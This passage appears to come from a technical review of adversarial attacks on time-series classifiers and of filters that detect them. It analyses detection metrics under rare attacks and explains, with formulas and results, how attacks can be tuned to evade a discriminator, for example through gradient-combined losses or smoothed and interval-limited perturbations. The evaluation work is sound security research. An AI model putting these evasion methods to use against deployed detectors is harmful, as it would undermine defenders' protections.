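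In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) found that the same type of filter detected some attacks much more accurately than others. The attacks aimed to change the slope of a forecast made by a share-price model. Luszczynski trained a four-layer convolutional network to detect each attack. Accuracy was 52.08% and 56.25% on two attacks that changed real prices by up to 2% of the stock's median price. It was 92.83% on series from a generative network trained to produce misleading price histories. That network made nearly the same series every time, so its output was easy to recognise.

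The two weaker figures correspond to 75 and 81 correct decisions out of 144, on the 72 test stocks and their 72 attacked copies, and neither is clearly better than guessing. Share prices are already jagged, which may hide the jagged trace that both attacks could well have left by taking clipped steps along the sign of the gradient, as BIM does. For the one stock whose figures Luszczynski gives, daily returns had a standard deviation of 1.6%, so a 2% change is not much more than an ordinary day's movement.

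Luszczynski also reports specificities of 28% and 26% for these two filters. Specificity is the share of one class that a classifier gets right, but the paper does not make clear whether that class is the originals or the attacked series. The filters either rejected almost three-quarters of the originals or passed almost three-quarters of the attacks. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so it cannot show a defender which one occurred.

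### The threshold when attacks are rare

The defender balances the two kinds of error by choosing the threshold $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. An accuracy figure describes the filter at one threshold, typically 0.5. That threshold treats the two errors as equally serious and suits a test set that is half attacks.

Attacks are likely to be much rarer in use. For this reason, *DODEM* (2023), a defence for industrial sensor data, treats detection as a search for unusual inputs. Suppose a system receives 10,000 series, 10 of them attacked, and the filter misclassifies attacked and original series at the same rate. A filter with 62% accuracy, like the one Pialla and colleagues tested on BIM, would catch about 6 of the attacks and reject about 3,800 originals. At 87%, the top of Kim and colleagues' range for BIM, it would catch about 9 attacks and reject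 about 1,300 originals, so only about one rejection in 150 would be an attack.

The ideal discriminator from the start of this section gives the same answer. If a share $\pi$ of incoming series are attacked, the odds that a particular series is an attack are

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid x)}{P(\text{original} \mid x)} = \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 10 in 10,000 series are attacks, the last factor is 1/999. A series that scores 0.9 then has odds of 9 to 999 of being an attack, which is a probability below 1%. A series is more likely than not to be an attack only if its score is above 0.999.

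A defender could therefore raise $\tau$ a long way. The number of attacks the filter would still catch depends on how the scores are distributed, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. The table below assumes that the scores of original and attacked series, after suitable rescaling, follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Accuracy with equal error rates | False alarm rate after setting $\tau$ | Attacks caught, of 10 | Originals rejected, of 9,990 |
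|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 38% | 6.2 | 3,796 |
| 62% | 1% | 0.4 | 100 |
| 62% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 87% | 13% | 8.7 | 1,299 |
| 87% | 1% | 4.7 | 100 |
| 87% | 0.1% | 2.0 | 10 |

Under this assumption, the better filter catches nearly half of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, so it could still be worth having, while the weaker one would be almost useless. Real scores could give better or worse results. If some attacks leave a trace unlike anything in the original series, a filter can catch those at a very high threshold, however badly it does on the rest.

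Training on normal data alone, as *DODEM* and the one-class detectors do, can still produce many false alarms. For example, a one-class detector that rejected a tenth of new originals would reject about 1,000 of the 9,990.

The defender can try to set the false alarm rate in advance by choosing $\tau$ from the scores of clean series. If 1% of clean series score above $\tau$, about 1% of future ones should too, as long as the data don't change. *ReLATE+* sets its threshold this way, at a high percentile of the scores on clean training data. On new clean data, the higher of its two flagging rates was between 3.7% and 12.2% for five of the six datasets. On the sixth, BasicMotions, the Fourier detector flagged every clean series but, for five of the seven attacks, none of the attacked series.

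*ReLATE+* uses these flags to judge whole batches, accepting a batch as clean if fewer than 13% of its series are flagged. This tolerates a fair number of false alarms, but it is unsuitable for detecting rare attacks. Ten attacks among 10,000 series would be far too few to notice because they can raise the flagged share by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Confirming that a filter has a low false alarm rate takes many original series. If the filter rejects none of $m$ original test series, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about $3/m$, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 original series with no false alarms. The Strawberry dataset has 370 test series, so rejecting none of its originals would show only that the rate is below about 0.8%.

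### Measuring whether an attack gets through

Detection accuracy describes the discriminator alone. For the whole pipeline, the measure that matters is the joint success rate, which in symbols is

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq y_i \ \text{and}\ D(x'_i) \le \tau\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If a share $p$ of the attacked series fool $f$ and a share $q$ pass $D$, then

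$$\max(0,\ p + q - 1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 attacked series fool the classifier $f$ and 80 pass the filter $D$. The joint rate, the share that do both, can be anything from 60% to 80%. It is 80% if the 20 series that $D$ rejects are the same 20 that failed to fool $f$, in which case the filter stops no attack that would have succeeded, and 60% if all 20 rejected series had fooled $f$. If the two outcomes were independent, it would be 64%. Larger perturbations tend to be better at fooling $f$ and easier for $D$ to detect, which would push the joint rate towards 60%.

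If a filter like Pialla and colleagues' made both errors equally often against BIM, it would pass 38% of the attacked series and reject 38% of the originals. By the same bounds, the joint success rate of an attack that fools $f$ 80% of the time would fall from 80% without the filter to between 18% and 38% with it.

A success rate also needs a baseline, because $f$ makes mistakes even without an attack. Suppose that $f$ misclassifies 10 of 100 original series, and that after an attack it misclassifies those 10 and 60 others. The error rate is 70%, but the attack caused only 60 of the errors. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) reports the fooling rate, which is the share of predictions that an attack changes. It would be 60% here, and it is always zero when there is no attack. On GunPoint, FGSM changed 6.4% of a residual network's predictions, while iFGSM changed 98.9%. A small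 flaw of the fooling rate is that it also counts changes from a wrong class to the right one. *GENADA* tests no detector, so its fooling rates are equivalent to $p$ above, and it does not measure $q$.

All these measures assume that a perturbed series still belongs to its original class. Pialla and colleagues checked this on about twenty datasets by giving each perturbed series the class of its nearest neighbour. The class usually stayed the same on most datasets, but on three, every perturbed series was assigned to a single class, which they interpret as a real change of class. If they are right, some predictions counted as errors on those datasets were correct, though the perturbation may also have caused the nearest-neighbour method to misclassify the series.

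### Efficiency, Concealability and Successfulness

Sokerin and colleagues measure attacks differently. Because some of their datasets have classes of unequal size, they use the $F_1$ score, which for a chosen class is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of series correctly assigned to the class, $FP$ the number wrongly assigned to it, and $FN$ the number that belong to it but were missed. They then define three measures:

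$$E = 1 - F_1(y, f(x')), \qquad C = 1 - F_1(y_D, D(x)), \qquad S = \frac{2CE}{C+E}$$

$E$ (Efficiency) is high when the classifier does badly on attacked series. $C$ (Concealability) is high when the discriminator does badly at telling original series from attacked ones, with $y_D$ as the true label, 0 or 1. $S$ (Successfulness) is the harmonic mean of $E$ and $C$, which stays close to the smaller of them. An attack with $E = 0.9$ and $C = 0.1$ therefore has $S = 0.18$, while one that scores 0.5 on both has $S = 0.5$.

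If $f$ makes errors, Efficiency is above zero even without an attack. Sokerin and colleagues' classifiers had $F_1$ scores above 0.75 in every case and above 0.9 in almost all, so Efficiency without an attack could be nearly 0.25 in the worst case.

Concealability is easy to misread as the share of attacks that pass the filter. Let $r$ be the share of attacked series that $D$ rejects and $a$ the false alarm rate. On a test set that is half original and half attacked, with attacked series as the class of interest,

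$$C = 1 - \frac{2r}{1 + r + a}$$

If $D$ rejects half of the attacked series and has no false alarms, $C$ is 0.33, although half of the attacks pass. If the false alarm rate rises to 20% and nothing else changes, $C$ rises to 0.41. This increase counts in the attacker's favour, but it comes only from the filter rejecting more originals, and the attack is no better hidden than before.

Successfulness is also limited because it combines two separate averages. Take 100 attacked series from two classes of equal size. Suppose half of each class fool $f$, and $D$ rejects exactly those and raises no false alarms. The other 50 pass the filter, but $f$ classifies them correctly. Efficiency is 0.5, Concealability is 0.33 and Successfulness is 0.4, but the joint success rate is zero because no attacked series both fools $f$ and passes the filter.

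Very weak attacks cause trouble for the same reason. If the perturbation is too small for $D$ to notice, Concealability is close to 1, and the classifier's own errors keep Efficiency above zero. Sokerin and colleagues report the iteration with the highest Successfulness for each attack, and they recognised that this could be the first one, before the attack had done much. They therefore consider only results after a minimum number of iterations (40 for iFGSM and PGD) or once Efficiency has passed 0.9. They do not report a joint success rate, and one cannot be calculated from $E$, $C$ and $S$.

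## Attacks that optimise against the discriminator

The detection rates reported so far come mostly from attacks that ignored the filter. An attacker who has the parameters of both the classifier $f$ and the discriminator $D$ can search for a perturbation that fools both. Sokerin and colleagues built such an attack for time series by adding one term to the loss in iFGSM:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\big[L(f(x^{(k)}), y) - \alpha \log D(x^{(k)})\big]\Big)$$

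The loss $L$ rises as $f$ becomes less confident in the true class, and $-\log D$ rises as the filter's score falls. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much evading the filter counts relative to fooling the classifier. (In BIM, $\alpha$ was the step size.) Both networks stay frozen.

Metzen and colleagues had used the same $-\log D$ term against their image detector in 2017, but they took the signs of the classifier's and detector's gradients separately and then added the signs with weights. If the classifier's sign has the larger weight, every pixel still moves in the direction that fools the classifier, but by a smaller step where the detector's gradient has the opposite sign. Sokerin and colleagues add the gradients before taking the sign, so every value moves by a full step and the larger gradient determines the direction. Where a time step has little effect on the classifier, the attack can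 therefore move its value in the direction that helps evade the filter.

### How hard each loss pushes

The discriminator computes a number $z$, called a logit, and converts it into a score with $D = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the filter term is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big(-\log D\big) = -(1 - D)$$

The gradient with respect to the discriminator's logit therefore has magnitude $1-D$. It is 0.95 when the score is 0.05 and the series already looks original, but only 0.01 when the score is 0.99 and the attacker most needs to lower it. The classifier's cross-entropy loss behaves the same way. If $p$ is the probability that $f$ gives the true class, the gradient with respect to that class's logit has magnitude $1-p$, which is largest once the attack has succeeded.

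A plain sum therefore tends to push hardest towards whichever goal the attack has already reached. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste. The attack uses its perturbation budget to lower an already low detector score while the classifier is still right, or to push an already fooled classifier further while the detector still flags the input. They also point out that the right weight may change during the attack.

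Sokerin and colleagues' second way of combining the losses avoids the choice of $\alpha$. Write $a$ for $L(f(x), y)$ and $d$ for $-\log D(x)$. The attack then maximises their harmonic mean, which has the gradient

$$\nabla_x \frac{2ad}{a+d} = \frac{2}{(a+d)^2}\Big(d^2\,\nabla_x a + a^2\,\nabla_x d\Big)$$

This points in the same direction as the gradient of the sum with $\alpha = (a/d)^2$, so the weight changes at every step to favour the smaller loss. The table shows each method's push against the filter per unit of push against the classifier. It leaves out how steeply each logit changes with $x$, which also affects the full gradients.

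| State of the series | $p$ | $D$ | Sum, $\alpha = 1$ | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.05 | 95 | 0.001 |
| Fools the classifier but not the filter | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 935 |
| Fools both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

With the sum, the attack starts by making an original series look even more original, and it hardly responds if the filter later becomes confident that the series is perturbed. The harmonic mean gives the filter little weight at the start and much more once the filter is confident. Another remedy would be to replace $-\log D$ with $\log(1-D)$, whose push has size $D$ and is therefore strongest when the filter is confident.

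### The cost of evading a linear filter

How much larger does a perturbation have to be if it must also get past the filter? There is an exact answer when both models are linear, meaning that their logits are weighted sums of the input values. Let $g$ be the direction that fools the classifier fastest and $v$ the direction that raises the filter's logit fastest. The attacker can remove from $g$ the part that lies along $v$:

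$$g_\perp = g - \frac{g \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

Moving along $g_\perp$ doesn't change the filter's score. If $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $v$, then $g_\perp$ is $\sin\theta$ times as long as $g$. A step of a given length along $g_\perp$ makes $\sin\theta$ times as much progress against the classifier, so the perturbation has to be $1/\sin\theta$ times as large. This factor is 1.25 when $\cos\theta = 0.6$ and about 3.2 when $\cos\theta = 0.95$. If the two directions coincide, no perturbation can fool the classifier without raising the filter's score. If $\cos\theta$ is zero or negative, the plain attack doesn't raise the score, so there is no need to remove the component of $g$ along $v$.

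The factor applies to the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation. A cap on each time step can make evasion harder, as the five-value example from the introduction to FGSM shows. The classifier's weighted sum starts at 0.4, and the attacker has to push it below zero by changing each value by at most 0.1. Suppose we add a filter that detects an upward spike at the second time step, with logit $10(-x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3) + 10.8$, and rejects scores above 0.5.

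| Changes to the five values | Classifier's sum | Filter's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.10 | Correct and accepted |
| −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 (FGSM) | −0.3 | 0.86 | Misclassified but rejected |
| 0, 0, 0, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Accepted but still correct |
| −0.05, +0.05, −0.05, −0.1, +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.45 | Misclassified and accepted |

In this example $1/\sin\theta$ is 1.48, but under the cap the required budget grows by a larger factor. An attack that leaves the filter's score unchanged can perturb only the last two values, so it needs a budget above 0.133. This is 2.3 times the 0.057 needed without a filter, which is why the attack in the third row fails. The attack in the fourth row succeeds because the filter accepts scores up to 0.5, so the attacker can raise the score a little.

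The weighted sum cannot find this solution, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The two gradients are exactly proportional on the first three values, so the same term, either the classifier's or the filter's, sets the direction of the step on all three. Below $\alpha \approx 0.044$, the attack follows the FGSM path, and the filter's score has just passed 0.5 by the time the prediction changes. Above that value, the attack moves the first three values the wrong way and the classifier becomes more confident in the true class. Smaller steps don't help, because each step strengthens the term that already dominates.

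Bryniarski and colleagues propose a selective attack that would succeed here. It follows the classifier's gradient until the prediction is wrong, then the detector's gradient until the prediction is right again, and repeats. With small enough steps, the last two values in the example would gradually move to their limits while the first three went back and forth near a solution.

Their orthogonal attack also alternates, but it removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other. In the example it would get stuck at the third row, because it is designed not to raise the filter's score, even when there is room to. One case in their image experiments looks similar. Against a detector that reads the classifier's internal activations, with a small budget and a 5% false alarm rate, the orthogonal attack succeeded 37% of the time and the selective one 83%. But against another detector at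 the same settings, the orthogonal attack did slightly better, at 93% to 91%.

### The hypercone and curved models

Sokerin and colleagues' third method also works on the gradients instead of the losses. It comes from *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which is about training a system on several goals ranked by importance. When improving a less important goal, that paper's method keeps each step within a cone of directions at most $90^\circ - \Delta$ from the gradient of the more important one.

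Here, let $u$ be the direction of unit length that lowers the filter's score fastest, $n$ the unit vector at right angles to $u$ in the plane of $u$ and $g$, and $\varphi$ the angle between $g$ and $u$. If $g$ lies outside the cone, the nearest direction inside it is

$$g_\Delta = \|g\|\,\sin(\varphi + \Delta)\,\big(\cos\Delta\; n + \sin\Delta\; u\big)$$

At $\Delta = 0$ this is $g_\perp$ from the linear case. A positive $\Delta$ tilts the step to lower the filter's score, and a negative $\Delta$ allows the score to rise. Sokerin and colleagues tried values of $\Delta$ from −0.5 to 1.0.

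Their text describes projecting the filter's gradient onto a cone around the classifier's gradient, but their formula does the reverse, as described above. They probably meant the formula, since they also note that a larger $\Delta$ gives the filter more influence, which is true only of the formula. The printed formula also omits the original method's rule that a gradient already inside the cone stays unchanged. Without that rule, the projection can remove a part of the gradient that would have helped with both goals.

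Taking the sign of the projected gradient can also undo the projection. Suppose the filter's logit has the gradient (3, 1) and the projected direction is (1, −3). These are perpendicular, so a small step along the projected direction leaves the logit unchanged. But iFGSM keeps only the signs, (1, −1), and a step that way raises the logit by $3 - 1 = 2$ times the step size. This may partly explain why the hypercone did badly in a comparison on the PowerCons dataset, where it was worse than the sum and the harmonic mean for three of the four types of network and better than both only for the recurrent one.

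Real classifiers and discriminators are not linear, so their gradients change direction as the series changes, and a step at right angles to the filter's gradient leaves the score unchanged only if it is very small. The 2024 work justifies a positive $\Delta$ on this basis, since a curved function can get worse even in a direction where its slope is zero. Bryniarski and colleagues also note that the gradients for the two goals often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards one goal undoes progress on the other.

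Curvature can also help the attacker. When two linear models have almost the same gradient, evasion requires a very large perturbation from any starting point. The gradients of curved models may be almost the same at the original series but quite different a few steps away, so the factor $1/\sin\theta$ at the starting point is only a local estimate. The actual size of the perturbation has to be measured in experiments.

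### Results on six datasets

On each of their six UCR datasets, Sokerin and colleagues attacked four types of classifier: PatchTST (a transformer), RNNAttention (a recurrent network), ResCNN (a convolutional network) and S4 (a state-space model, which carries a compressed summary of the series forward through time). The table's last column converts their Concealability measure, $C$, into $(1-C)/(1+C)$, the share of attacks that the filter would catch if it raised no false alarms.

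| Attack | Mean Efficiency | Mean Concealability | Mean Successfulness | Attacks caught, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iFGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 | 61% |
| Smoothed attack of Pialla and colleagues | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 | 22% |
| iFGSM with the harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 | 11% |
| iFGSM with the sum | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 | 6.5% |

The percentages are approximate because they come from converting an average, which can give a different result from averaging the converted values. With no false alarms, the average catch rate could be from 61% to 76% for the plain attack and from 6.5% to 12% for the sum. Even so, the filters caught most plain attacks and few adapted ones. The adapted attacks were modestly less effective against the classifier, whose mean $F_1$ score on attacked series was 0.14 under the plain attack, 0.18 with the harmonic mean and 0.26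 with the sum.

The averages hide a wide spread. The next table gives Successfulness for the plain attack and then for the sum.

| Dataset | PatchTST | RNNAttention | ResCNN | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.46 → 1.00 | 0.66 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 1.00 |
| FreezerRegularTrain | 0.05 → 1.00 | 0.08 → 0.94 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.09 → 0.95 |
| GunPoint | 0.02 → 0.80 | 0.01 → 0.51 | 0.28 → 0.74 | 0.29 → 0.89 |
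| GunPointMaleVersusFemale | 0.03 → 0.67 | 0.29 → 0.42 | 0.34 → 1.00 | 0.16 → 0.58 |
| PowerCons | 0.19 → 0.97 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.64 | 0.40 → 0.82 |
| Strawberry | 0.05 → 0.77 | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.45 | 0.12 → 0.80 |

Adding the filter term never lowered Successfulness, and it raised it by more than 0.1 in 21 of the 24 combinations. In two of the other three, ResCNN on Coffee and on FreezerRegularTrain, the plain attack already scored at least 0.996. These filters missed nearly every plain attack, even though Sokerin and colleagues had trained them on such attacks, so these two cases can't show whether adapting the attack helps. In the third, the recurrent network on PowerCons, the plain attack did not do well and adding the filter term barely helped, raising Successfulness from 0.376 to 0.379.

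Recurrent networks were the hardest to attack using the sum. The attack's Successfulness against them averaged 0.63, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for the other three types. The discriminator was usually recurrent too, so the difficulty could come from either network or both.

A successfulness of exactly 1 means that the filter caught none of the attacked series and the classifier misclassified every series in the chosen class, so every attacked series in that class fooled both models. Other values normally can't show whether the same series fooled both. The sum attack has a reported successfulness of 1.0 in six combinations, four of them on the very small Coffee dataset.

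Neither way of combining the losses was clearly better. The sum had the higher Successfulness in 13 combinations and the harmonic mean in seven, with four ties. The harmonic mean did much better on Strawberry with ResCNN (0.97 against 0.45), and the sum did much better on FreezerRegularTrain with the recurrent network (0.94 against 0.47). On average, the sum evaded the filter more often but fooled the classifier less often. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the sum mainly targets the filter at first, but the best value of $\alpha$ varies and may matter more.

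The attack also worked with PGD, which is a stricter test because it caps the total change. Successfulness rose in all 24 combinations, from an average of 0.28 to 0.67. The smallest gain was again on PowerCons, from 0.277 to 0.281 with S4. However, Sokerin and colleagues tried caps from 0.05 to 1, and on normalised data a cap of 1 lets every value move by a full standard deviation.

### What the experiment measures

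In these experiments, Sokerin and colleagues use the same discriminator to guide the attack and to score it. This is a fair test of what an attacker can do with full access to the filter, which a defender should know. But it shows only that the attack evades that particular filter, and a second filter trained separately might respond to different traces.

Sokerin and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that the adapted attack leaves fewer artefacts and produces series closer to the originals. They support this with plotted examples in which both versions of the attack have the same strength and both change the classifier's prediction. The filter's score is close to 1 for the plain version and below 0.2 for the adapted one. The examples show that evasion doesn't always need a larger perturbation. However, the team tuned $\alpha$ for these examples to keep the attack hidden, and the attack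 itself optimises for a low filter score. A measure that played no part in the attack, such as the smoothness $s$ or the judgement of people who had not seen the originals, would be better evidence.

This experiment measures the attacker's advantage before the defender reacts, because Sokerin and colleagues trained every discriminator on plain attacks and did not retrain any on the adapted ones. A filter that catches 6.5% of a new attack might catch far more after training on examples of it, as happened when Metzen and colleagues retrained their image detector.

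The scores are probably somewhat too high because the team chose the attack settings, as well as the iteration, by Successfulness, separately for each combination of dataset and model. The sum attack had 24 settings to choose from (four step sizes times six values of $\alpha$), so it had more chances of a lucky score than an attack with only a step size to tune. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because the harmonic mean has no $\alpha$ and did just as well. An attacker with both models could also try many settings and send only a series that works, but the reported averages are a less reliable forecast for an attacker who has to fix the settings in advance.

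The comparison with the smoothed attack of Pialla and colleagues is less informative. That attack had its own discriminators, so the 22% and 6.5% catch rates come from different filters. The smoothed attack also doesn't use the filter's gradient, so it would be expected to evade the filter less often than an attack that does.

Sokerin and colleagues report the scores without the step size, number of steps or total change behind each one, so their results also don't show how much larger the successful perturbations were than those of the plain attack. In the linear case, $1/\sin\theta$ estimates this increase. Their version of iFGSM allows the attack to move the series further, and some of the adapted attacks may have succeeded that way.

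The 2026 follow-up *GENADA* shares two authors and three datasets with the original study. Baronov and colleagues train a network to generate perturbations quickly, but they test it against classifiers without a filter, so these questions remain open. They suggest that discriminator-based objectives could make the perturbations harder to notice in future.

The strongest support from another team comes from work on images. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors and measured the share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector at a fixed false alarm rate, which Sokerin and colleagues did not measure. Their attacks also had a harder goal, because each image had to be classified as a particular wrong class chosen at random. The detectors' original evaluations had reported attack success rates of 13% or less. The orthogonal attack succeeded every time against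 all four detectors when each pixel could change by about 3% of its range and the false alarm rate was 5%. The researchers who designed two of the detectors confirmed that the attacked images evaded them.

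## Attacks that avoid leaving a trace

An attacker without the discriminator's parameters cannot follow its gradient but can still guess what the filter detects. Most of the filters described so far respond to jaggedness or disorder, so a perturbation with little of either has a good chance of passing. Such an attack uses the classifier's gradient, or just its predictions, and never queries the filter.

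### Penalising the sawtooth

The smooth gradient method of Pialla and colleagues adds a penalty for jaggedness to the attack itself. It looks for the perturbation $\eta$ that minimises

$$-\mu\, D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\eta)\big) + \alpha\,\|\eta\|_2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} |\eta_{t+1} - \eta_t|$$

The first term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities have moved from those for the original series. The second is the overall length of the perturbation, and the third adds up the differences between neighbouring perturbation values. Pialla and colleagues set all three weights to 1 and minimise the expression by gradient descent from a random start. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives their unsmoothed gradient attack.

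Suppose a series has 128 values and two possible classes, and a perturbation lowers the probability of the original class from 99% to 1%. The divergence is 4.5. If the perturbation alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the third term is $127 \times 0.2 = 25.4$, which is far larger than the divergence. If it rises to +0.1 once and later returns to zero, the third term is 0.2. The second term is at most 1.13 in either case, so the single rise scores better if it also fools the classifier.

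The penalty doesn't remove every trace. It is the same for a sudden jump of 0.1 as for a gradual climb of 0.1 over ten steps, but the jump adds 100 times as much to the smoothness measure $s$. A filter that responds to isolated steps could therefore still detect such a jump.

Smoothing makes the attack less successful. The unsmoothed version changed more predictions on almost every dataset in the UCR archive. Pialla and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on two datasets, Beef and Car, and success fell on both as the penalty grew. They suggest that spikes and sawtooth patterns help to fool the classifier. The smooth attack did especially poorly on datasets whose classes are very distinct or whose series are already smooth. The latter is a problem for the attacker because a sawtooth is easiest to see in a smooth series.

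The smooth attack and BIM did about equally well overall, each ahead on roughly half of the datasets. In Sokerin and colleagues' tests, the smooth attack did clearly worse than plain iFGSM, but their iFGSM was uncapped, which gave it an advantage.

Smoothing helped only modestly against a trained filter. Pialla and colleagues' small network rejected attacked series more often than originals by 24 points under BIM, 13 points under the unsmoothed gradient attack and 9 points under the smooth attack. Replacing BIM's fixed-size steps therefore accounted for 11 of the 15 points of improvement, and the smoothness penalty accounted for the other four.

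### Changing a few short stretches

Kim and colleagues took a different approach. They had found that BIM stands out most on flat stretches and that many of its changes are unnecessary. Their trend-adaptive interval attack addresses both problems:

1. For each time step $t$, measure the local variability of the original series over a window of $w = 5$ values:

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=t}^{t+w-1}(x_i - \bar{x}_t)^2}$$

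2. Give each time step its own budget, $\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon\,\sigma_t/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest $\sigma_t$ in the series.
3. Compute the classifier's loss on the current perturbed series. If the classifier is already wrong, subtract a penalty, with weight $c$, for departing from the local budgets:

$$L(f(x'), y) - c\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(x') \neq y\big]\sum_t \Big|\,|x'_t - x_t| - \varepsilon_t\Big|$$

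4. Compute the gradient $g$ of this quantity and add it up over each window, $G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+w-1} g_i$.
5. Select the stretches where $G_t$ is at or above a threshold.
6. Move the values in those stretches by one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and return all other values to their originals.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for 20 iterations. If the classifier is still right halfway through, lower the threshold gradually so that more stretches qualify.

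The local budgets can make a large difference on a flat stretch. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in the steepest part of a series and 0.02 in a flat part, a budget of 0.1 in the steep part shrinks to 0.004 in the flat one. An alternating perturbation of that size would raise $s$ on the flat stretch by about 11%, instead of the 68-fold rise calculated earlier for the full budget. These budgets are not strict limits, though. The penalty applies only after the classifier has been fooled, so the attack first searches freely within the overall cap of 0.1 and then tries to reduce what it has found. (The formula as printed also penalises changes smaller than the local budget, but the text describes a penalty only on larger ones, which makes more sense.)

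Summing the gradient over a window also discourages sawtooth patterns. Where the gradient keeps changing sign, its values cancel out, so the attack is unlikely to select that window. It tends to choose windows where it can push several neighbouring values in the same direction.

BIM had raised the sample entropy of one series from 0.08 to 0.30. On the same series, the interval attack left both sample entropy and detrended fluctuation at their original 0.08, to two decimal places. It changed five of the 128 points (3.91%), and the SVM did not detect it. The attack took 0.06 seconds, about the same as BIM.

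### Results on 55 datasets

Kim and colleagues ran the attack against three types of network, again with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The first three results columns show the SVM's average detection accuracy on the 55 datasets where it detected standard attacks better than chance. The last three show average attack success with an SVM filter in place, on 54 of those datasets.

| Network | Detection, FGSM | Detection, BIM | Detection, interval attack | Success, FGSM | Success, BIM | Success, interval attack |
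|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 88% | 87% | 62% | 6% | 7% | 41% |
| Convolutional | 87% | 81% | 64% | 6% | 16% | 53% |
| Recurrent | 85% | 78% | 61% | 6% | 15% | 44% |

The detection test left out datasets where the SVM could not detect even the standard attacks, which made the test harder for the attacker.

The SVM was still more than 78% accurate against the interval attack in 19 of the 165 pairings of dataset and network, and reached 90% on StarLightCurves with the recurrent network. On FreezerRegularTrain, its accuracy was 85% when the attack targeted the fully connected network but 51% when it targeted the recurrent one. Occasionally the interval attack was easier to detect than BIM. For example, on Trace with the recurrent network, accuracy was 54% against BIM and 67% against the interval attack.

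Most of the improvement comes from changing fewer time points. When Kim and colleagues added only interval selection to BIM, average detection accuracy fell to between 63% and 65%. Adding only the local budgets lowered it to between 66% and 69%. Using both gave the 61% to 64% in the table, so the local budgets lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points once the attack was selecting intervals.

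The choice of interval matters too. When Kim and colleagues kept BIM's changes only in randomly chosen places, using the same number of points as the interval attack, they fooled the classifier less often on every dataset. The gradient therefore identified stretches to which the classifier was unusually sensitive, which explains how so few changes could be enough.

Concentrating the changes also makes them harder for this SVM to detect, because both of its features summarise the whole series. In the flat series from the earlier calculation, an alternating perturbation of only five of the 128 points roughly triples the average $s$ instead of raising it 68-fold, even though those five points are just as jagged as before. A filter that recorded the most jagged window, instead of an average over all windows, might detect the change. Kim and colleagues did not test such a filter, and they designed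 the attack after studying the two measures their SVM uses, so the attack's success against other filters is uncertain.

### How much the filter still stopped

For the success rates in the table, Kim and colleagues give a formula for the conditional rate, which is the share of attacked series passing the filter that also fool the classifier. But in their text they describe the joint rate, which is the share of all attacked series that both pass the filter and fool the classifier. If 20 of 100 attacked series pass and 10 of those fool the classifier, the conditional rate is 50% and the joint rate is 10%.

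The reported success rates appear to be joint rates. On Coffee, the nonzero rates are 46.43%, 64.29%, 89.29% and 96.43%, which correspond to 13, 18, 25 and 27 of the 28 test series. A conditional rate is a share of only the series that passed the filter, so it would give these figures only if the filter had let through nearly everything, including all of the BIM series. However, the 4.78% reported for the convolutional network on Strawberry does not correspond to a whole number of its 370 test series. Some rows may be mislabelled, so the averages are safer to use than the results for single datasets.

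Kim and colleagues also used a different filter in this experiment from the one that produced the detection accuracies. They trained it on FGSM, BIM and the interval attack together, to represent a powerful defence, but it may have been weaker against the interval attack. On Coffee with the recurrent network, 27 of the 28 attacked series got past it and fooled the classifier, so it rejected at most one. Its accuracy on a balanced test could therefore be no higher than 52%, while the SVM in the first experiment was 77% accurate for the same dataset and network. This is probably because the first SVM had to recognise only one attack, while the second had to find a single boundary for three. The second task is closer to what an operator would face.

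To work out how much the filter stopped, we also need the success rates without it. Kim and colleagues show these in a graph but give no averages, and say only that the interval attack's rates were similar to BIM's. An attack can't succeed more often with the filter than without it, so the interval attack's unfiltered success rates against the three networks must have been at least its filtered rates of 41%, 53% and 44%. If BIM's unfiltered rates were about the same, the filter stopped at least 83%, 69% and 66% of the BIM attacks that would have succeeded. It stopped at most 59%, 47% and 56% of the interval attacks that would have succeeded, reaching those figures only if every attack would have succeeded without it.

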